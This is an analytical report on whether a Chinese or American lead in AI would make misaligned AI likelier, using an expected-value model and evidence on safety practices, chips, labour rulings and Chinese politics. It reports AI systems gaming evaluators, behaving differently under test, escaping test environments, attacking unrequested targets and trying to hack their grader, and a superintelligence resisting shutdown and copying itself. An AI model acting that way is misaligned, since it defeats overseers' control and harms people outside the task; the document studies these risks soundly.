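# Rival AI developers' safety practices and the risk of misaligned AI if a rival wins

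## How a rival's victory and misaligned AI overlap

Companies in the United States and China are training artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do a growing share of skilled work. Some researchers expect such systems to surpass people at nearly every mental task, a level they call superintelligence. Some writers on security believe that whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else. This raises two fears, that a rival power will win and that humans will lose control of the AI, whoever builds it.

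A rival's victory and misaligned AI could happen together, because a China that built the decisive system might fail to control it. People often treat the two as separate dangers. The American investor Marc Andreessen did so in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, when he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Whether China is more or less likely than the United States to lose control of such a system depends on their developers' safety practices, and the answer can change how bad a rival's victory looks.

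### Misalignment, control and victory

Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Such aims can arise because developers train modern systems instead of specifying their aims directly. They run a system on many examples and tasks, score the results, and adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, training can reward a stand-in for what the developers want. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Second, the system can learn the wrong lesson from its training. Another team trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the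 agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

As long as the coin stayed in the same place, an agent seeking the coin would have behaved identically to one seeking that spot. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out more generally that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so developers may learn which one they have instilled only after they release the system. Testing is of limited help because leading systems can often tell a test from real use and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

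An aligned system, then, does what its developers intend, which does not guarantee that it does good. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Bengio and colleagues use "misaligned" more broadly, to also cover conflict with the intentions of users or society. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing rivals because it separates what the rival wants from what the rival's AI does.

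Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and list three conditions. The system must have the abilities needed to undermine control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Misalignment creates the tendency. A misaligned system may therefore do little harm if it is weak or if its developers have confined it, and they can retrain it. Rendall and colleagues argue, however, that a superintelligent misaligned system would have a strong incentive to stop people switching it off, since that would thwart almost any aim it might have, and that it could spread copies of itself through the internet.

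Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some of the researchers whose work Bengio and colleagues review consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless lists loss of control among four categories of risk that need particular attention, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Some evidence now comes from a real incident. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations in August 2026 of a hacking incident that involved agents of the American company OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

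A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. A rival victory means that a competing state or company builds the AI that determines who shapes the future.

Analysts disagree about whether any one system could be so decisive. Some worry that superintelligence might cancel a nuclear deterrent by finding an adversary's missile submarines or building a leak-proof missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence. Others think that espionage would soon wipe out any advantage. If these sceptics are right, victory is a matter of degree, and its consequences would be correspondingly smaller.

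### Two futures under one name

If a rival wins, it may control the decisive AI it has built, or nobody may control it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, argues that either prospect gives other states a reason to interfere. A state that rushes for superiority and loses control of its AI endangers every other state, and one that succeeds in controlling a highly capable AI also threatens the survival of its peers.

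A rival that controls its AI and a rival that loses control of it may well call for the same response from a government deciding whether to sabotage the rival's data centre. But the two cases are very different for anyone judging how bad the rival's victory would be. If the rival directs its AI, the outcome depends on what the rival wants, and people elsewhere may keep some influence over it or at least be able to bargain. If nobody directs the AI, the rival's leaders have no more say over what follows than the people they beat.

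In the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) considers the less familiar risk that a rival loses control of its AI. She cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China and notes that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have recently escaped test environments and broken into other systems. She wants the United States and China to slow the race and open direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information. This proposal makes sense if a rival might lose control of its AI, but it would do much less for someone who worries only about a rival that keeps full control.

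The home side may also fail to align what it builds, so there are four combinations of winner and result. Three values are enough to describe them if a misaligned superintelligence is equally bad whichever country built it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make the same simplification in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their game-theory model of two competing states, each state can have a safe win, a safe loss (the other side wins without disaster), or a catastrophe that ruins everyone. They call the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence a public cost because it falls on both the developer and the rival.

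### The arithmetic

Let pH be the chance that the AI is misaligned if the home side wins, and pR the chance that it is misaligned if the rival wins. "Misaligned" here means misaligned and powerful enough that people cannot take control back. Let VH be the value of an aligned future that the home side leads, VR the value of an aligned future that the rival leads, and VM the value of a future with misaligned AI in charge. Weighting each value by its chance gives:

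Home side wins: (1 − pH) × VH + pH × VM

Rival wins: (1 − pR) × VR + pR × VM

The home side's advantage, meaning how much better its own victory would be than the rival's, is the upper line minus the lower. Adding and subtracting (1 − pH) × VR, and then collecting terms, turns the difference into:

Advantage = (1 − pH)(VH − VR) + (pR − pH)(VR − VM)

The term before the plus sign reflects the developers' values. It is the difference in value between the two aligned futures, multiplied by the probability that the home side's AI is aligned, because the developers' values make no difference if the AI ignores them. The term after the plus sign reflects safety practices. It is the difference between the two sides' risks of misalignment, multiplied by how much the world loses if the rival's AI is misaligned rather than aligned.

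Some invented numbers illustrate how the two parts trade off. VH is 100 and VM is 0 throughout. VR is taken as given, because how highly anyone should value a rival's aligned future is a separate question.

| Case | VR | pH | pR | Values term | Safety term | Home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival less careful | 70 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Rival more careful, futures close in value | 90 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 | −9 | −1 |
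| Both sides likely to fail | 70 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

With a less careful rival, both the chance of alignment and the winner's values favour a home victory, and the difference in values accounts for most of the advantage. No amount of care by the rival could reverse the result, because a home victory is worth 80 (a 0.8 chance of 100) and a rival certain to align its AI would deliver only 70.

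When the two aligned futures are closer in value, safety practice can determine which side's victory is better. If the rival's aligned future is worth 90 and the rival runs half the home side's risk, its victory has an expected value of 81, against 80 for the home side's. The rival's victory is better by the home side's own values whenever pR is below about 0.11.

In the case where both sides will probably fail to align their AI, the gap between the aligned futures is still 30 points, as it was with the less careful rival. But the chance of reaching the better one is only one in ten, so the values term falls from 24 to 3. Beating the rival adds 6.5 points. Cutting the home side's own risk, pH, from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 10, but only if the home side wins, because safer AI at home does no good if the rival's system prevails. If each side has an even chance of winning, making the home victory certain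 would add 3.25 points, and cutting pH to 0.8 would add 5. The cut adds more as long as the home side's chance of winning is above roughly 0.4.

The split between values and safety depends partly on how the advantage is written. One can equally well write it as (1 − pR)(VH − VR) + (pR − pH)(VH − VM), which weights the difference in risk by the value of the home side's future instead of the rival's. For the less careful rival, this gives 21 for values and 10 for safety, where the table has 24 and 7, but the total is still 31. So a statement such as "most of the advantage comes from values" is reliable only when the gap between the two parts is wide.

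A very low VR can justify accepting a high risk of misaligned AI at home. Someone who puts the rival's aligned future at 10 should accept almost a 0.9 chance of it before preferring a rival certain to align its own AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and say that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. If someone rates the rival's aligned future below misaligned AI, so that VR is less than VM, the safety term changes sign and a careless rival becomes preferable to a careful one.

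Good estimates of pH and pR do not exist. Roussel and colleagues assign a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe to a state that races, based partly on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster on this scale. The 15 per cent figure is for AI in general and is the same whichever state is racing, so when both race, pR equals pH and the safety term drops out. This is a reasonable choice for a model about whether states should pause, but it doesn't help estimate how the risks of two particular developers differ.

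The formula also treats each risk as fixed, although racing may raise both, and today's rival may not resemble the one that eventually wins. A single policy can change several of the quantities at once. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies should hold a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities, and says this lead would strengthen efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. If Anthropic is right, the policy would make a home victory more likely and might also lower pR. These effects do not simply add up, because a safer rival reduces the advantage of winning.

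### Who counts as the rival

The same arithmetic works from China's side, where an observer would put Chinese developers under pH and American ones under pR. The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that people in China took notice when Anthropic researchers warned that powerful models could escape human control, and that Chinese officials were already preparing for similar dangers. Chinese officials also regard some American models as dangerous. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, identified Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as cybersecurity risks to the country. Chen was concerned about what such models enable attackers to do, rather than about misalignment, and he did not allege that anyone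 had used either model against China.

The chances of misalignment are facts about developers, so two well-informed observers in Washington and Beijing ought to agree on them, but the values depend on the observer. In the table's case of a less careful rival, suppose both observers accept that American developers run a risk of 0.2 and Chinese developers 0.3. An American observer who values an aligned Chinese future at 70 finds an advantage of 31 in an American victory. A Chinese observer who values an aligned American future at 70 gets 21 for values and −7 for safety, and so still prefers a Chinese victory by 14 points, despite agreeing that American developers are safer. If the Chinese observer valued the aligned American future at 90 instead, the total would be −2, in favour of an American victory.

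Companies can make the same calculation about each other. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between two superpowers and one among a handful of companies. Suppose an engineer at an American developer thinks that an aligned future would be worth 100 if the engineer's own firm led it and 98 if a domestic competitor did. If the firm's risk of producing misaligned AI is 0.2, the competitor is the better winner at a risk of 0.18. When companies' values hardly differ, the comparison depends almost entirely on safety practices, so a company that justifies its haste by the need to beat a domestic competitor is in effect claiming to be the more careful of the two.

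When the United States is the home side and China the rival, people hold three views on the safety term. Some think a Chinese victory would make misaligned AI more likely, which puts pR above pH and strengthens the case for an American win. Others think China would be at least as careful as the United States, which makes the safety term zero or negative. A third group, including Rendall and colleagues, thinks racing matters more than who wins, because haste makes misaligned AI more likely on both sides.

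## The view that a Chinese victory would make misaligned AI more likely

In an October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) concluded that supporting the United States over China in AI does not merely reflect personal circumstances. OscarD expected most people to live fairly well in a future led by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), but thought such a future would miss the much greater value that moral progress could bring in a more liberal one. That is a judgement about VR, the value of an aligned Chinese future. OscarD also argued that a Chinese lead would make misaligned AI more likely, which matters even to someone who likes the party's aims.

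### Less effort and a narrower lead

Most research on misaligned AI and its remedies has come from the West. Some has begun to appear in China, but OscarD's impression is that far fewer people there deeply understand the danger. On this view, a Chinese project in the lead would by default put less effort than an American one into preventing its AI from taking over.

OscarD attributes part of this gap to the West's general lead in AI research rather than to any deep cultural difference. This concession weakens the argument, because if safety research tends to develop wherever the most advanced AI is, China would probably have more of it after overtaking the United States than it has now. The shortage would persist mainly if China overtook quickly, before its researchers had spent much time with systems dangerous enough to worry them.

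OscarD's next argument does not depend on Chinese developers being careless. American developers are ahead, so if China takes the lead, it will probably be by a small margin, with both countries racing recklessly to avoid falling behind. The United States could more plausibly have a large lead, which would let it slow down at the crucial moment and invest in safety. OscarD leaves open whether it would do so.

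Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly argued in a February 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the two countries are neck and neck, nothing stops either from pushing on. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the policy paper that proposes a lead of 12 to 24 months, argues that companies with a competitor close behind would feel pressure to release models before taking prudent safety measures, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

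On this argument, a Chinese victory could be more dangerous even if the two countries' developers are equally careful. To use invented numbers, suppose that a developer in either country has a 0.1 chance of producing misaligned AI when it has a large lead and uses it for safety work, and a 0.3 chance in a close race. If China can win only a close race, pR is 0.3. If half of the possible American victories come with a large lead, pH is 0.2.

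But the difference arises only because the two victories happen in different kinds of race. In a close race, both sides run a risk of 0.3, so the safety term is zero whoever wins. The narrow-lead argument therefore supports widening the American lead, for instance by restricting China's supply of chips, but not cutting corners on safety to win a race that will stay close.

This view also assumes that American and Chinese companies are competing for the same thing. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, said that they appear not to be. On Lohn's account, American companies are trying to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, including AI that can improve itself, while Chinese companies are competing to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for many purposes. If so, much of the pressure to rush towards superintelligence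 comes from competition among American companies, and a wider lead over China would not remove it. Chinese companies might change their aims once the frontier was within reach.

OscarD raises one consideration against this view. If China took the lead, its government would probably have centralised control of the country's developers, which could reduce racing between Chinese projects and leave more room for safety work. OscarD thinks this effect is relatively weak and that centralisation creates other problems, without naming them. One reason to agree that the effect is weak is that merging Chinese projects would not reduce racing with the United States, which is the subject of the narrow-lead argument.

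### Asking about developers before leaders

People comparing Chinese and American AI often go straight to national leaders and ask which government is more righteous or abuses human rights less. A commenter in the 2025 thread *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI?*, on the forum LessWrong, proposed starting elsewhere. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, and USG is the US government.) Before asking what a country's leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence, the commenter wrote, one should ask whether its laboratories seem likely to produce one. The comment offered four ways of finding out:

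- Does the country have counterparts to the American and British government institutes that study AI safety, and to independent groups such as METR, which evaluates frontier models?
- Have any of its prominent scientists warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival, as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have?
- Have its developers published safety frameworks as detailed as those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, or discussed how they would align a superintelligence? (A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.)
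- Have employees resigned in protest at poor safety policies, as some have at OpenAI, or resisted military uses of their work?

The commenter gave two reasons why the answers matter. A laboratory with no plan for aligning superintelligence is perhaps less likely to align it, and officials who see AI only as a source of economic and military strength will probably make worse decisions at the critical time. The commenter had many criticisms of the United States but thought that China often seemed not to be considering the problem at all. A reply in the thread cited a May 2024 count of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, so some people in China were working on the problem even then.

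These questions are better than a general comparison of political systems because they concern the organisations that would train the AI. Still, the answers are evidence of concern about safety rather than success in achieving it. A detailed framework lowers the risk only if the company follows it even when that means giving something up. Resignations are especially hard to interpret, because an employee who leaves in protest shows both that staff care about safety and that someone with inside knowledge thought the company was handling it badly.

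Erich Grunewald, in a highly rated comment in the same thread, named opacity, state censorship and state control of the media as reasons not to prefer AGI development in China. Such secrecy could raise pR directly, because outsiders cannot press a developer to fix a failure they never hear about. It also makes the absence of reported protests or accidents in China weak evidence about what happens inside its laboratories.

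### Misalignment, misuse and authoritarian power

Many prominent advocates of an American lead worry mainly about something other than misalignment. One is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent AI, who published the influential essay *Situational Awareness* in 2024. According to a *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the essay warns that if China reached superintelligence first, it might establish a stable global totalitarian regime. That outcome requires an AI that obeys the regime, so it belongs with the values term.

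Aschenbrenner also connects the race to safety, in a section of the essay headed "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". He expects vastly superhuman AI to follow about a year after AGI, which would make a lead of a few months very different from a lead of two years. He also argues that American safety work will be mostly irrelevant if someone else steals the trained model. A thief would gain the model's capabilities without having to adopt the precautions.

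Amodei's public arguments have likewise been largely about power. In a January 2025 essay, written after DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model, he called for export controls so that China would not "take a commanding lead on the global stage", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*. A year later, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he presented denying chips to China as a defence against authoritarian states. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

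In September 2026, however, Amodei put misalignment first, warning that "CCP-associated projects will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). He added that even if those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In the arithmetic, the first concern corresponds to a higher pR and the second to a low VR.

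The claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks is hard to reconcile with the rest of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei describes the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, in which the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. He writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may still be more careful than Chinese ones, but showing that requires evidence about both.

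Anthropic has mostly offered evidence about misuse. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the company, told a House committee that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient", because people can misuse AI and because AI can act in ways its creators did not intend. His comparison of Chinese and American models was about misuse. He said that DeepSeek's systems carried the same risks as American ones without the same safeguards. To support its claim that Chinese safety practices are not on a par with American ones, Anthropic points out that few Chinese developers publish safety results and that some Chinese models readily comply with malicious requests.

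A model that helps a would-be terrorist because nobody trained it to refuse is dangerous but not necessarily misaligned in the sense used here, since it may be behaving as its developers expected. Weak safeguards are therefore at most indirect evidence about misalignment. They suggest that a developer puts little effort into safety in general, but a company could neglect refusals and still work hard to keep control of its own systems, or do the reverse.

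American officials mostly argue from national strength and security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance" and credited the lead with making Beijing willing to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese AI models to Huawei telecoms equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked, and then cost billions of dollars to remove. The report also finds that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect, which is closer to a concern about misalignment. However, the developer could have put hidden behaviour there on purpose, which would make it sabotage rather than misalignment.

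### Whether a lead would be spent on safety

Some of the premises behind this view can be checked now. Anyone can compare what American and Chinese developers publish, test and promise, and researchers can measure the current gap in capability. Two other premises are forecasts, namely that China would lead only narrowly and that more safety work would substantially lower the risk. In support of the second, Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour, but that they can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

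The argument also depends on the leader using its lead for safety. In the invented example, suppose an American developer with a large lead does this only half the time, and otherwise runs the same 0.3 risk as in a close race. Its average risk with a large lead rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and pH rises from 0.2 to 0.25. If it never uses the lead for safety, pH equals pR and the narrow-lead argument adds nothing.

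According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed by more. A lead of 12 to 24 months would therefore be just about enough for the extra year or two that he wants. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the actual lead was at least several months. Its favourable scenario for 2028 has American models 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". Using that lead to slow down would normally shrink it, so the United States could slow down and still extend its lead only if China slowed down too, whether because of export controls or by agreement. Amodei supports pursuing both. Anthropic says that a large lead would give democracies breathing room, but it describes them using it to set rules and norms for AI, and does not promise to hold back development.

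The company made a more concrete commitment in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The 14-day wait is an experiment and is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

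Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer inadequate almost beyond words. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Anthropic's models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Adding the six-week delay brings the total to about four months, well short of an extra year.

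Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has shown good faith by giving up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission many times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the record is mixed, with Anthropic sometimes doing the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes not. He still agrees with Amodei that the American advantage over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

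No promise from Anthropic would determine what happens to the American lead, because no single company controls it. If only Anthropic waited a year, OpenAI or another American competitor could use that year to move ahead, and the country would have slowed very little. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, though he acknowledges that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support. Whether an American lead gives developers more time for safety work depends at least as much on an agreement among American companies, or a law binding them, as on the size of the lead over China.

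Trying to build a large lead may also be risky. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were nearing AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. OscarD is unsure whether a country far behind would accept that it has little chance of winning or become desperate.

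## The view that China would be at least as careful

The case for expecting as much care from China as from the United States rests on Chinese leaders' determination to stay in power. An AI that nobody controls could end the Chinese Communist Party's rule, just as a coup or an invasion could, so the Party has a selfish reason to prevent such an AI. If that reason is strong enough, pR could be as low as pH or lower, even if the Party cares little about people elsewhere.

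### A ruling party's reason to stop AI

Victor Shih, a political scientist who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, thinks the Chinese Communist Party guards its power even when its survival is not in danger. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, he said its leaders would accept deaths or a few years of slower growth rather than loosen their hold on the banks or let scientists become more independent.

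Shih pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who would probably oversee any large national AI project. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China must invest in AI but cannot go all out without knowing what the brakes are. Shih contrasted this with the United States, where nearly every company is trying to reach AGI as soon as possible. He expects the Party to put people in government agencies and in companies that use AI to stop it if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already pull the plug, because every major internet company in China has a team that can. Shih inferred this from how China polices the internet and offered no direct evidence about DeepSeek.

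The argument has persuaded some people who fear runaway AI and dislike the Party, because the more ruthlessly the Party clings to power, the less likely it seems to hand that power to a machine. But American politicians would also lose their power to a runaway AI, so pR is lower than pH only if Chinese leaders are quicker to see the danger or better placed to act on it. This is somewhat plausible because the Party habitually treats new technologies and institutions as possible rivals and already has staff inside companies, while American presidents expect to leave office anyway and have mostly left AI development to private firms.

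The same trait may make an aligned Chinese future worse, because a party that would stop an AI to keep its power would presumably also use an obedient AI to keep it. Suppose an American observer values that future at 70, on the earlier scale where an aligned American future is worth 100, and puts China's risk of misaligned AI at only 0.1. A Chinese victory is then worth 63 (0.9 × 70), and the observer should prefer it only if the American risk is above 0.37.

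It is also unclear how much of the Party's fear, if any, is about misaligned AI. Shih spoke mainly of hostile people, abroad or within the Party, who might use AI to undermine its authority. When Patel asked what would make the team at DeepSeek shut down its AI, Shih's first example was an AI producing material related to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, faster than censors could control it. Staff watching for that would be monitoring the output of a public service, and might miss an AI that copied itself out of a research laboratory without producing any banned material.

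Wanting to stay in power also gives Chinese leaders a reason to race. Shih said that competition with the United States matters a great deal to Xi Jinping personally, and that "he wants to win". Chinese leaders who cared only about keeping power might believe that stopping would hand victory to the United States. If they also saw a 40% chance that an American victory would bring them down, they would keep building until they put the risk of losing control of their own AI above 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that American officials might accept a similar gamble. An agreement that both countries could enforce would weaken this motive, because China could stop without handing victory to the United States.

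### The Nvidia chips

Supporters of this view can point out that when the United States offered a better chip than China could make, Beijing largely kept it out, even though Chinese developers are behind the American frontier and short of computing power. A government that put winning the AI race first would presumably let them buy the best chips they could get.

Nvidia's H200 chip is a generation behind the company's best but very useful for training AI models. President Trump cleared it for sale to approved Chinese customers in December 2025. The following month, Chinese officials told customs agents to block it and technology firms to buy it only when necessary, according to sources cited in HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*. Beijing soon appeared to relent, with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent given permission to buy more than 400,000 of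 the chips in total, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*. But as of mid-May, Chinese companies had not bought any, according to the Brookings commentary *Ball game's over* (2026).

The block has since given way to tight rationing. In August, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* relayed a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Beijing wanted them to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese companies clearly wanted more of the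 chips than Beijing was letting in, since sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier.

So Beijing did accept slower progress, but its reasons seem to have had little to do with the dangers of AI. Brookings offers several other explanations. The most straightforward is that officials want a Chinese chip industry and will tolerate weaker AI models until they have one. They did something similar with bank cards in the early 2000s, when they kept the better networks, Visa and Mastercard, out of the domestic market while China UnionPay caught up. Mastercard didn't get its licence until 2020.

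Officials also had reason to doubt that the supply would last. In April 2025 Washington banned a weaker Nvidia chip it had allowed, the H20, and lifted the ban three months later. Brookings adds that Chinese companies can partly do without American chips, for instance by designing models to run on Huawei's. It also says Beijing seems to care more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about having the most capable model. HotHardware says the January block may have been a bargaining move.

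The refusal may also have been less of a sacrifice than it appears. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, although Brookings judges the scale to be marginal. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia product that American rules allow.

Most of these explanations describe a government that expects to catch up later. A government holding back because it thought AI was dangerous would have little reason to build up a domestic supply of chips for training it. The refusal suggests that Chinese officials do not expect the next year or two to decide the contest. That makes them less likely to race now, but it also weakens the argument from the Party's love of power, since officials who think superintelligence is far off have no pressing reason to watch for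 an AI that might overthrow them. They could also start racing if they came to expect it sooner. A possible sign of such a shift came in July, when Beijing moved to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

### Workers replaced by AI

A second piece of evidence is an April 2026 ruling by the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court in favor of a quality assurance supervisor, known only as Zhou, whose employer had replaced him with AI. The company had offered him another job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and fired him when he refused. Under Chinese law an employer can end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances". The court held that this usually means something like a relocation or a merger, and that replacing Zhou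 with AI did not qualify, according to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). In The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), Zhou's lawyer called it significant that the court had designated the ruling as one other courts can follow.

Courts and arbitrators in other cities have reached similar decisions. A Guangzhou company that dismissed a graphic designer with 41,000 yuan in severance had to pay him another 35,000 yuan, or about $5,200 (Michigan Public, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, 2026). A company that has to keep or retrain people whose work AI has taken over pays for both the people and the AI. Some companies will therefore buy less AI, leaving developers less money to train the next model.

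The effect is probably small. The Beijing news site Qianlong (2026) reported that the judge in Guangzhou said courts must decide each case on its facts, so an employer could still win if AI had made a job obsolete in a way the company could neither foresee nor control. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the Chinese state lacks the capacity to enforce its labour laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so. Chinese firms, encouraged by the country's leaders, are adopting AI on a scale that "far outpaces" that of American firms.

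The rulings also have an ordinary political explanation. China's economy is sluggish, and in June nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 could not find work. Fortune (2026) reports that Party planners have signalled they are willing to put a stable labour market first. According to The Next Web, the rulings are as much about keeping order as about interpreting contracts. That fits Shih's view that the Party is alert to threats to its rule. But the Party has long understood the threat of mass unemployment, and judges can address it under existing labour law. An AI escaping its developers' control would be a new threat, and these rulings don't restrict how anyone trains AI.

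### One project instead of many

If Beijing merged the country's developers into one project, it would reduce the domestic racing that OscarD described and leave fewer places where something could go wrong. Brookings names eight Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance. If each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a powerful system, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A single project would be safer than the eight combined even if its risk were several times that of any one of them.

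This calculation exaggerates the benefit if only one or two of the eight could build a system powerful enough to be dangerous, or if they would all make the same mistakes. A merged project would also have more chips and could reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and it would have no domestic competitor whose different methods might expose an error. Much would depend on who ran it. Shih ranks Ding among the better choices in the leadership, but says Xi has promoted some people with poor records, perhaps because they depend on him.

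China does not have a single national project, and its chip policy suggests that it isn't building one. AsiaOne's report describes several companies each getting about 10,000 H200s, whereas a government building such a project would have given them all to one developer. Patel asked Shih how Beijing might direct every Huawei chip to DeepSeek. Shih said that Xi could order it or create a new body to do it, but that for now officials seemed to be building data centres through the existing chain of command. An American government could also merge its developers, so centralisation favours China only if Beijing is more likely to do it.

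### Bad news and working brakes

To stop an AI that is out of control, someone must notice the problem and tell a person with the authority to act. Critics of authoritarian government doubt that the message would get through, and often cite Chernobyl. Soviet designers learned in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of the type of reactor used there. Although the Soviet Union did not want its reactors to explode, the designers had neither fixed the fault nor made the danger clear to operators by April 1986, when the crew at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button and the reactor exploded.

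Shih's account of Chinese politics gives reasons to expect similar failures. Xi now makes many decisions in small groups with people who nearly all rank below him, and Shih said that nobody would dare to disagree with him. Xi has purged officials who seemed to be stalling. An engineer or official who reported that the country's leading AI project had to stop would be obstructing something Xi badly wants. Shih also blames the Party's repeated policy mistakes on its instinct to protect its power, the same instinct that is supposed to make it careful with AI.

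But in Shih's account, specialists lecture the Politburo and then face unscripted questions, and he suspects that Xi is better prepared than current American leaders. A professor's warning that AI might escape human control could well reach China's top leaders. Reporting that a particular system has already misbehaved is much harder, because the report may ruin the career of the person who makes it or of their boss.

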